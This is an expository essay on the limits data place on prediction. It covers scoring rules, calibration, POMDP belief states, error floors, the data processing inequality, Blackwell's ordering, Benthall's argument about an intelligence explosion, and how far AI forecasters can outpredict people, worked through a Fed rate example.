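# How Limited Data Bounds Prediction, and How Far AI Drawing on Many Real-Time Data Streams Can Out-Predict Humans

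## What a forecast is made from and how it is scored

A forecaster is a person or machine that uses past observations to estimate how likely future events are. Examples include a meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain, a trader who prices an interest-rate rise, and a program that estimates next week's influenza admissions. All work from a partial record of the world. Computers can now draw on many data streams at once, so they may be able to predict better than people do. A data stream is a source that keeps delivering observations, such as a satellite, a price feed or a news wire. The main questions are what limits a forecaster, what more data and more varied data add, and how far people should trust the resulting forecasts.

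### From the world to a probability

The world produces signals, and sensors record some of them. "Sensor" here includes a household survey or a reporter in a courtroom as well as a thermometer. Memory stores part of the record, and processing turns what is stored into a forecast, stated as a probability. No step can pass on more information than it received, so if no sensor recorded a fact, better memory and processing cannot recover it, except as far as it can be inferred from other recorded facts.

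Psychologists have long distinguished forecast errors that come from the environment from those that come from the forecaster. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", which separates the environment from the person's judgement, and uses weather forecasting as an example. A forecast can fail because the weather was hard to predict or because the forecaster misread good charts, and the failure alone does not show which. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) divides forecasting skill further. Its components include how predictable the environment is, how accurately the information system reports it, how reliably the forecaster takes in and then processes the information, and what biases affect the final numbers.

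### One question, two forecasters

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee meets on 26 and 27 January 2027. Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events, has a market on whether the committee will raise its benchmark interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The price of a "yes" implied a 47% chance on 21 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Fed January Hike Odds Fall to 47%* (2026), and a 63.5% chance by 2 December, according to the same outlet's *Fed January Hike Odds Jump to 63.5%* (2026).

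A contract's wording determines what has to be predicted, so it matters before any data do. Polymarket's contract counts the change from the rate just before the January meeting. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, trades a contract on whether the top of the Fed's target range will be above 4.25% after that meeting. If the Fed raised by half a point in December and then held, Kalshi's contract would pay out on "yes", but a Polymarket bet on a January rise would lose.

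Suppose a human analyst takes up the Polymarket question on 4 December. The signals come from the hiring and pricing decisions of millions of firms and the thinking of a dozen voting officials. Sensors pick up some of these signals, but late. The Fed published the minutes of its 27–28 October meeting three weeks later, on 18 November. According to the minutes, officials voted 10–2 to leave the rate unchanged, both dissenters preferred a rise, and "almost all participants" thought further rises would likely be appropriate. EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%* (2026) reported that US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, which is evidence against a rise. It also reported that market pricing implied a 92.6% chance of a quarter-point rise in December, with the remaining probability on a larger one, so the analyst can expect January to start from a higher rate.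 No public record shows what the officials have told one another in private since October.

She remembers some earlier rate cycles and has a folder of notes, but she has forgotten most of what she once read. She then has to process the information she has. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the forecasting project described below, advises starting with the "outside view" (how often has the committee raised rates in situations like this one?) and then adjusting for the particulars, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

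Adjusting well usually means breaking the question into parts. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, retells how a skilled forecaster, Bill Flack, handled the question of whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first checked whether a test could detect polonium after so many years, since it decays quickly. Then he listed the ways it could have got there: Israel might have poisoned Arafat, Palestinian enemies might have, or someone might have contaminated the body after death. Each extra route raised the probability of a positive test, as did needing a positive result from only one of two laboratories. The Fed analyst can also list the routes to a January rise, but she can follow only a few at once. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's estimate that people's mental simulations run to about three causal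 factors and six steps. The analyst weighs inflation, jobs and the mood of the committee, and writes down 60%.

An AI forecaster is a system built on a large language model that searches for information and states probabilities for real-world questions. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions and write out arguments. Its training cutoff is the date when that text ends. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and adding them to the model's input. In the Fed question, a model with an August cutoff would start from the wrong interest rate without retrieval, because the Fed raised its range to 3.75–4.00% on 16 September 2026.

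Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the usual design of an AI forecaster. Developers take a leading general-purpose model and wrap it in a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process with prompts, search tools and rules for starting subagents (copies of the model that each pursue one part of the problem). The post describes a trial of one such system, from the company FutureSearch, on whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 it gave a probability of 7%, which nobody can score before 2040. The answer came with 212 sources and an argument much like Flack's in form, except that every condition had to hold at once: a biological breakthrough, quick approval, wide adoption, and a way of measuring the result.

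Given the Fed question, such a system would find the same minutes, payroll figures and market prices that the analyst found. It has no sensors of its own, and it has no more access than she does to what officials say in private. Whatever advantage it has over her must come from the later links, from how many pages it can hold at once and what it does with them. (Holding a page and making use of it are different things, for machines as for people.)

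### Turning probabilities into scores

The Fed's decision in January won't prove the analyst's 60% right or wrong, because one outcome is very little evidence about a probability. Scoring needs many questions and a better measure than the share of correct calls. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Hit rates also ignore confidence. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) treats the hit-or-miss count as a rule that registers only which side of a threshold the forecast fell on, so with a 50% threshold, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

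The Brier score takes into account how confident a forecast was. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, or (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average it over questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, and with natural logarithms, always forecasting 50% scores 0.693. Here are both scores for four invented forecasts.

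| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central bank raises its rate | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Governing party wins the election | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| Strike lasts beyond Friday | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| Ceasefire holds for a month | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| Mean | | | 0.125 | 0.400 |

In the third row, the forecaster gave 20% to an event that did not happen, so the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. The logarithmic score uses the remaining 80%, which she gave to the strike ending in time, so it is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223.

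*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the logarithmic score using the product of the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, the product is about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for someone who said 50% each time. If the events are independent, the product is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole run of outcomes. Adding up logarithmic scores ranks forecasters in the same order as this product.

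The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the forecaster had given the ceasefire 99%, her Brier score on that question would have been 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and her logarithmic score would have been 4.6. At 100%, her logarithmic score would have been infinite, and her average would have stayed infinite however accurate her later forecasts were.

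The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. If nine out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each of the ten a 99% chance gets a better Brier score than one who gave each 70% (0.098 against 0.130), but a worse logarithmic score (0.470 against 0.441). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that sound scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever runs a comparison has to choose a rule that suits the use. Of two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

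Both rules do share one property, which statisticians call strict propriety: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes, and only by doing that. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. If she believes the probability is q and states p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q. If she believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding up to 100% gives a worse score of 0.30. The second term stays the same whatever she reports. It leads to the idea of an error floor, which is the best expected score any forecaster could reach from a given set of observations.

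Timing affects scores too. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the event it concerns. Polymarket's 47% forecast had a horizon of 67 days, and its 63.5% forecast had a horizon of 56 days. The later forecast will have a better Brier score than the earlier one if the rise happens (0.13 against 0.28) and a worse score if it doesn't (0.40 against 0.22). A forecaster who answers later has usually seen more information, so a fair comparison uses forecasts of the same questions made at the same time.

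### Calibration and discrimination

An average score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 days, 18 of which are wet, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of which are wet. She is equally well calibrated, but she also separates wetter days from drier ones, so her score is 0.12. A third forecaster sorts the days the same way but says 60% for the wetter group and 50% for the drier one. His score is 0.236, worse than the first forecaster's, because his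 probabilities are poorly calibrated.

The third forecaster's problem is easy to fix. Anyone with his track record can see that his "60%" means 90% and relabel it. Relabelling can't help the first forecaster, because his forecasts don't differ between wet and dry days. He needs an observation that does differ, such as a barometer reading. More data therefore matters mainly for discrimination, while a forecaster can often improve calibration with only a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

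### Superforecasters and a trap in their scores

The usual human benchmark comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US Director of National Intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams forecast the same world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date or whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt. IARPA picked the questions, and Kokotajlo notes that it aimed for ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it put the most accurate 2% into elite teams and named them superforecasters. The word now covers anyone with a proven record among the most accurate in such tournaments, which AI forecasters have also begun to enter. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year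 to the next, far more than would be expected by chance, though working in elite teams may partly explain this. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that ordinary volunteers were also more accurate in teams than alone.

The project's published Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale defined above, because Mellers and colleagues add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". A forecast of 75% for an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 on their scale and 0.0625 on the one-term scale. Halving their score converts it exactly to the one-term scale for yes/no questions, but not for questions with three or more answers. The tournament included some of those, which is why spreading the probability evenly over all the answers scored 0.53 in its first two years, rather than the 0.50 it would score on yes/no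 questions alone.

Even the project's leaders have mixed up the one-term and two-term formulas. Their chapter *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* scores a forecast that gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of staying in power. It presents the two-term formula but reports the one-term scores, 0.16 if he stayed and 0.36 if he fell. The two-term formula gives 0.32 and 0.72.

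## What the sensors miss

The Fed analyst cannot see what the voting officials think, so she infers it from minutes, payroll figures and market prices. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the true state of the world is hidden and the forecaster gets only observations that depend on it.

### A belief about a hidden state

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot moving around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and its sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction, so even with a map it can't reliably determine its location from its current observation alone. If it reacted only to that observation, it would do the same thing in all places that looked alike, so it needs some memory of where it has been.

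Their solution is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world could be in. The robot might be almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance it is on the fifth. A single best guess would discard most of this information, including the fact that the robot is unsure and should go and read a sign.

The standard formal model of all this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations, along with three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o on arriving in s′. The third function gives the reward for each action in each state.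 After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all the old states s predicts where the world has moved. The O term then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and her colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, with the goal on the third. The robot recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look identical, and it starts out equally likely to be on any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and a wall at either end keeps it in the row. After the move, it has a one-in-three chance of being on the goal. It doesn't see the goal, which rules out the third square and leaves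 probabilities of 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. A second move east, again without seeing the goal, raises the probability of the fourth square to 73.6%, up from one in three at the start.

If the robot's model of the world is correct and it can list every possible state, a correctly computed belief state contains everything the past observations imply about the present, so the robot could forget the observations. Nobody can meet these conditions for an economy, so forecasters keep a rough substitute in their heads or on a computer. The analyst gets her 60% from such a substitute by adding up the probabilities of the situations in which the committee raises its rate.

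### The error floor

Suppose that 30% is the prior probability of a flood, meaning the probability before any reading comes in. A sensor answers yes or no, and it is right 80% of the time whether or not a flood is coming. After a "yes", the probability of a flood is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

and after a "no" it is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. A forecaster who states the correct probability q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q), so the expected score in every case follows directly. The table also includes a second sensor that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

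| Readings | How often | Correct forecast | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sensor | 100% | 30% | 0.210 |
| One sensor: yes | 38% | 63.2% | 0.233 |
| One sensor: no | 62% | 9.7% | 0.087 |
| **One sensor, average** | | | **0.143** |
| Two sensors: both yes | 22% | 87.3% | 0.111 |
| Two sensors: they disagree | 32% | 30% | 0.210 |
| Two sensors: both no | 46% | 2.6% | 0.025 |
| **Two sensors, average** | | | **0.103** |

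A "yes" from a single sensor leaves the forecaster less sure than before, because it moves her estimate from 30% to nearer 50%. The sensor helps only on average. Two sensors give conflicting readings almost a third of the time, which returns her to her original 30%. Each added sensor also helps less than the one before. The first lowers the expected score by 0.067, the second by 0.039, and a third of the same kind would lower it by 0.027. The second sensor would help less if its errors overlapped with the first's, and if it always gave the same reading as the first, the score would stay at 0.143.

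Each average in the table is an error floor, the lowest expected error that any intelligence can achieve from the same readings. A forecaster who states a probability of p when the readings justify q adds a penalty of (p − q)² to the floor, and better reasoning can reduce only that penalty. For example, a forecaster who is told that the sensor is 80% accurate might say 80% after a "yes" and 20% after a "no", forgetting that floods are uncommon. Her average error is then 0.160 instead of 0.143, so careful thought could reduce it by 0.017. A second sensor would reduce the error of someone who already reasons perfectly by more than twice that amount.

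A lucky forecaster can beat the floor over a short run of questions. The floor depends on the set of readings and the horizon as well as the event. Outside invented examples, nobody knows q, so nobody knows exactly where the floor is. In some systems, such as the atmosphere, part of the floor would remain even with very dense instruments, because tiny unmeasured differences grow.

Under the logarithmic score, these quantities have names from information theory. Entropy is the expected score of someone who knows only the prior, which is 0.611 for the flood. Conditional entropy is the expected score of someone who also has the readings and uses them perfectly, so it is the error floor for this scoring rule. It is 0.447 with one sensor and 0.335 with two. Mutual information is the drop from entropy to conditional entropy, and it measures how much the readings reveal about the flood. It is 0.164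 with one sensor and 0.276 with two. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) derives all of these from one general definition, the lowest average loss that any rule for using the data can achieve. It also divides that loss by the loss with no data, which gives a scale from 0 (the data determine the outcome) to 1 (they are useless). Under the Brier score, this ratio is 0.68 for one flood sensor and 0.49 for two.

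### Why more computation does not help

If the forecaster sees only a clerk's copy of the sensor readings, and the clerk writes down the opposite reading one time in ten, the copy is right 74% of the time and the floor on her error rises from 0.143 to 0.168. Studying the copy for longer can't bring the floor back to 0.143, because nothing in it shows which entries the clerk reversed.

This is a case of the data processing inequality. If Y is the event, Z the data, and Z′ anything computed from Z alone, then

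I(Y; Z) ≥ I(Y; Z′)

where I is mutual information. In plain words, no computation on data adds information about the world. van Rooyen proves a general version with an argument that needs almost no mathematics. Anyone who holds the original readings can imitate the clerk by reversing one reading in ten at random, and then do whatever the reader of the report would have done. Every score that is possible from the report is therefore possible from the readings. Some processing loses nothing, for example when the forecaster replaces a long list of independent readings from identical sensors with a count of how many said yes.

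People sometimes overlook two limits on the inequality. First, it applies to what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract. A satellite image contains at least as much information as the flood map a program makes from it, but most people would forecast better with the map. Second, the inequality requires that Z′ come from Z alone. A language model that reads the clerk's report may well forecast better than a person who reads the same report, and one possible reason is that its training text described a thousand earlier floods. If so, the model has a second source of data, and its better forecast is consistent with the inequality.

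### When one source is better than another

Mutual information gives each source a single number for a given prior, so it can rank any two sources, but the ranking may not suit a particular user. Suppose a town can buy only one of two flood gauges. The first has a low trigger level, so it rings before every flood but also on half the occasions when no flood follows. The second has a high trigger level, so it never gives a false alarm but misses half the floods. With a 30% chance of a flood, the second gauge gives more mutual information (0.215 against 0.162) and a better expected Brier score (0.124 against 0.162).

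The town should still buy the low-trigger gauge if it loses 5 by evacuating and 100 in an unwarned flood. With that gauge, it evacuates only when the alarm rings, and its average loss is 3.25. With the high-trigger gauge, there is still an 18% chance of a flood when the alarm doesn't ring, so the town has to evacuate every time and loses 5. A relief charity should buy the high-trigger gauge if it loses 100 by flying supplies to a town that stays dry and 20 by failing to fly them to one that floods. That gauge reduces its average loss to 3. With the low-trigger gauge, a flood is slightly less likely than not even after an alarm, so the charity never flies supplies and loses 6 on average, the same as with no gauge.

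The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such disagreements cannot arise. Under his ordering, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) defines it, source P ranks above source Q if and only if every decision maker is at least as well off with P. Blackwell's theorem shows that this holds exactly when someone could produce Q by adding noise to P, so there is no need to check every decision maker. Q is then called a "garbling" of P. The clerk's report is a garbling of the sensor, so nobody should prefer the report, whatever their stakes or prior. Neither gauge is a garbling of the other. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) notes that this must be true whenever two users strictly prefer different sources.

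The ordering is therefore partial, and many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that, for a yes/no event, sources can be compared by two kinds of error, here false alarms and missed floods. A source that does better than another on one kind of error and worse on the other often cannot be ranked against it.

*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) notes that Blackwell's result is stronger than the data processing inequality. The inequality implies that a garbled source never has more mutual information than the original, but a source with less mutual information than another is not necessarily a garbling of it. For example, the low-trigger gauge has less mutual information than the other gauge without being a garbling of it, and the town is right to want the low-trigger gauge.

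The choice of scoring rule matters less when one source ranks above another in Blackwell's ordering. Pruss (2025) connects this ordering to proper scoring rules, which include the Brier and logarithmic scores. The higher-ranked source has an error floor at least as low as the other's under every proper scoring rule. When neither source ranks above the other, which one is better can depend on the rule, as it can when comparing forecasters.

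### Benthall's four factors

The error floor is relevant to an argument about how powerful AI could become. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI that improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself and leads to an "intelligence explosion". He expressed the rate of improvement as optimization power (the effort going into it) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to being improved). If the effort grows with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Benthall points out that recalcitrance might also grow. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly instead of exploding.

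To find out whether recalcitrance rises, Benthall looks at prediction, reasoning that getting smarter in any domain partly means predicting it better. He models the predictor as a Bayesian reasoner and lists four ways it could improve.

Computational accuracy is how faithfully the system carries out the Bayesian update, and its limit is a perfect update. Speed is how quickly the system completes the update, and the hardware sets the maximum. The prior is the set of probabilities the system starts with before it receives any data. Benthall regards the prior as fixed because, by definition, it holds whatever the system did not learn from data, and no intelligent method could improve it. He gives no upper bound for data and lists its recalcitrance as "Unknown". More data is not always better, since a biased sample can make predictions worse. A system also cannot get new data just by modifying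 itself, because it has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict.

The split of the expected Brier score into penalty and floor matches this list fairly well. Better accuracy, more speed or a better prior can shrink the gap between p and q, but only new readings lower the floor. *Don't Fear the Reaper* ends by recommending that people worried about AI focus more on who controls data and computing hardware and less on the design of algorithms. Objections of this general kind are still current. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists "epistemic" bottlenecks, along with computing and physical ones, among the main criticisms of the intelligence explosion.

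When Benthall posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a thread also titled *Don't Fear the Reaper*, the most damaging reply was that he had proved that a ceiling exists and then written as if it were low. An upper limit on self-improvement matters little if it lies far above human ability. This objection seems right. In the flood example, the person who forgot the base rate was only 0.017 above the floor, but that figure depends entirely on how the example is set up. On a hard question with thousands of relevant documents, a person could be much further from the floor, and we can't use the four factors to work out how far. Benthall himself says his case is not decisive.

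Another commenter objected to the treatment of the prior. If reasoning were only repeated use of Bayes' rule, people would differ only in speed and data. Much of the skill lies in finding good approximations when data and memory are short, and people and machines can learn better starting assumptions from experience. Benthall could answer that whatever a system learns from experience counts as data. That would keep the definition intact, but it wouldn't make improvement any harder. The forecaster who said 80% and 20% was in effect using a prior of 50%, and checking old flood records would correct it without any new sensor.

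### Going out for more data

An AI can act to get more data. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), gathering information is one of the things an agent can do, and Kaelbling and colleagues make no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that reveal it. A robot that stops to ask for directions uses some time and learns something, and a good policy weighs the time against the information. Benthall's claim concerns only self-modification, so an AI that seeks out data does not contradict it. But the claim then applies only to a very confined sort of AI, one that does not go out for new data.

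Intelligence also affects how much an agent gains from the data it buys. Suppose the first flood sensor is free and a reading from the second costs money. The second reading improves the expected score by only 0.014 after a "no" from the first, but by 0.080 after a "yes". An agent that buys the second reading only after a "yes" pays 38% of the time and gets 77% of the benefit of buying it every time. A better reasoner can therefore reach a lower floor on the same budget because it can tell which readings are worth buying, so Benthall's factors are not as separate as his list suggests.

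Some useful data can't be bought. With enough money, the Fed analyst could get private spending figures before the official statistics come out. But she can't legitimately buy the committee's confidential discussions, and no record exists of a decision an official hasn't made yet. She can only wait for him to get closer to deciding, which reduces how far ahead she can predict. People close to events may also notice things that no machine receives, such as how the river looks from a kitchen window.

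Stored records probably weaken Benthall's conclusion most. A commenter in the LessWrong thread described a "data overhang", in which an AI with internet access would have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time. Such a system could improve its forecasts by processing that data faster or better, without collecting more. If an archive holds both flood readings and a forecaster has looked at only one, reading the other takes her from 0.143 to 0.103. To an outsider, this looks like getting a new sensor. It is consistent with the data processing inequality because the floor for the whole archive was already 0.103. The abstract of Sotala's paper on superintelligence, which appears in the same thread, concludes that prediction has real limits but that an AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, which is close to the opposite of Benthall's conclusion.

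The part of Benthall's argument that follows from the mathematics holds up. A system cannot get below the error floor of the readings it holds by rewriting its own code, and once it has extracted everything from them, further gains have to come from new observations. How fast those arrive depends partly on the world. To support his claim about the intelligence explosion, Benthall would also have to show that data become harder to get at least in proportion to intelligence, over the range that matters, but he only raises the possibility that data become harder to find. The theorem also doesn't determine how much better an AI could predict than people who have the same public record. That depends on how far people's forecast errors are above the floor, which has to be measured.

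## What memory and processing lose

A forecaster with access to every relevant reading can still score worse than the error floor, because she may have forgotten part of the record or be unable to work out what it implies. In either case, her forecast p differs from the probability q that the full record justifies, which adds the (p − q)² penalty to her error.

### What a forecaster has to remember

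Suppose that 10% of strikes in some industry end within a week, and nothing visible at the start distinguishes them from the rest. A forecaster who knew the rate would say 10% every time and expect a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If another forecaster has to estimate the rate from n past strikes, the average squared error of her estimate is 0.09/n. This error adds to her expected score, so remembering more strikes brings the score closer to 0.09 but never below it. The error adds 0.009 if she remembers ten strikes and only 0.00009 if she remembers 1,000.

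So a short memory worsens her Brier score only a little, but it can worsen her logarithmic score far more. There is a 35% chance that none of her ten strikes ended within a week. If she then forecasts 0%, her logarithmic score becomes infinite the first time a later strike ends that quickly.

She only needs to remember how many strikes there were and how many ended within a week. She can forget the firms, the dates and the order. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, meaning that forecasts made from it can be as good as forecasts made from the full data. The robot's belief state is also a sufficient statistic if the robot has a correct map.

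Whether a summary is sufficient depends on how the world works. If strikes have become shorter over the years, the two totals mix old cases with new ones, and she also needs the dates. If public-sector strikes end sooner, she needs separate totals for each sector. She can't recover the dates or the separate totals if she has kept only the two combined totals.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, work out how much of a record is worth keeping. They define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a series. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, then a past of length T and a future of length T′ share

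S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′).

For pure noise, the entropy of the whole stretch is the sum of the entropies of its parts, so the predictive information is zero.

In one simulated chain of a billion "spins", each pointing up or down, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. The direction of the last spin, a single binary digit, was therefore a sufficient statistic for predicting the next, and earlier spins added nothing. In a second chain, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. A longer stretch of spins then gave a better estimate of the current strength, and predictive information grew with the logarithm of the stretch's length. In a third chain, distant spins also influenced each other. There were always weaker links left to learn, so predictive information grew faster still.

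If a series follows a rule with K unknown numbers, N observations contain roughly (K/2) log₂ N bits of information about the future. The strike forecaster's rule has one unknown number. Her 1,000 cases have an entropy of 469 bits, of which only about 5 help predict future strikes. With 10,000 cases, the entropy would be 4,690 bits, of which fewer than 7 would help. Bialek and colleagues prove that this useful fraction shrinks towards zero as the record of any such stable process gets longer.

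Forecasters with small memories benefit from this only if they know in advance which few bits to keep. The Fed analyst couldn't have known last spring which speeches would matter for a January decision. A machine that stores all the speeches can compute the right statistic once the question is known.

### Information that a forecaster can use

Storing all the data doesn't help someone who can't work out what it implies. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they are useless to an analyst who can't break the code.

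Their definition replaces the best possible use of the data with the best use open to a particular forecaster. Let V be the set of prediction rules she is able to apply. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected logarithmic score that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from data X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without the data. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

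If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

In a hypothetical town, a river gauge reads low, normal or high equally often. The town floods after every high reading and never after a normal one. It also floods after every low reading, because a low reading means that ice is holding back water upstream and will soon give way. A forecaster whose probabilities can only rise or fall in a straight line with the reading does best by ignoring the gauge and always giving a 67% chance of flooding, for a Brier score of 0.222. A forecaster who can use a curve predicts every flood and gets a perfect score of zero. The forum post *more on predicting agents* describes the same failure in general terms, using a predictor that can represent only simple polynomials. Such a predictor will usually mispredict an agent that acts on a more complex polynomial, even though it can observe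 the agent.

Now someone adds a column to the gauge's log that gives each reading's distance from normal. The straight-line forecaster can use this column to predict every flood. Simple arithmetic on readings she already had has raised the usable information from zero to 0.637, the flood's full entropy.

The data processing inequality concerns a reasoner with no limits, so such gains don't violate it, although Xu and colleagues describe them as violations. For that reasoner, the original readings already determined every flood, so the error floor was zero before anyone added the column. The arithmetic only removed extra error that came from the forecaster's own limits.

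A forecaster with more rules to choose from needs more examples to choose well. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information, which grows with the richness of V and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A forecaster who remembers only ten cases may do better with the straight line. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea of usable information to the intermediate results that a neural network computes from its input. These can contain a lot of information about the answer in a form that the next stage can't use.

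Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask what a forecaster with limited computing time can learn from a dataset. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term, epiplexity, is the length of the program in bits. It measures how much structure the forecaster has to learn. The second term, time-bounded entropy, is the part of the data that still looks random to her. Both depend on T, so the same data can look random to one forecaster and orderly to another.

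Finzi and colleagues experimented with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran several rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The rules involve no chance and the models see the whole starting row, so the lowest possible error is zero for every rule. The models soon learned to predict rule 15 perfectly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54 as they got more computing power.

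A further experiment combined missing data with limited computing by running rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the models' loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible without those cells. The computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. Missing data can therefore raise the minimum loss and also increase the computing needed to reach it.

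Nobody knows how much of an economy behaves like rule 54, where more computing helps, and how much like rule 30. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is relevant to a particular task. Their results do show that data can look random to a forecaster even if it is predictable in principle.

### How much a person can take in

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, based on how many different outcomes a person can select among in a given time. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so typing conveys about 10 bits a second. Competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded take in about 12 bits a second, and a champion at memorising binary digits manages 5. The paper's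 figures for reading (28 to 45) and recognising objects (30 to 50) are higher, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, not the brain's total activity. For example, it counts which key a person hits but not how hard they hit it.

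For a forecaster, the low rate matters mostly because it limits how much of the record she can get through. At one bit per letter, the reading figure works out at roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. FutureSearch's answer about the common cold came with 212 sources after five minutes. If they averaged 2,000 words each, a person would need between 13 and 21 hours to read them once. (A long list of sources doesn't prove that the system made good use of them all.)

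She also can't keep much of it in mind at once. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now, has room for about four "chunks", or meaningful groups of items. The digits 911 007 101 123 make four chunks, as *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates. It also reports that people can hold about eight digits but only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people recalled about three chunks, whether single words or well-learned pairs, when they couldn't rehearse silently. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. An experienced analyst can probably fit more into each chunk, for instance by remembering a whole earlier rate cycle as a single unit.

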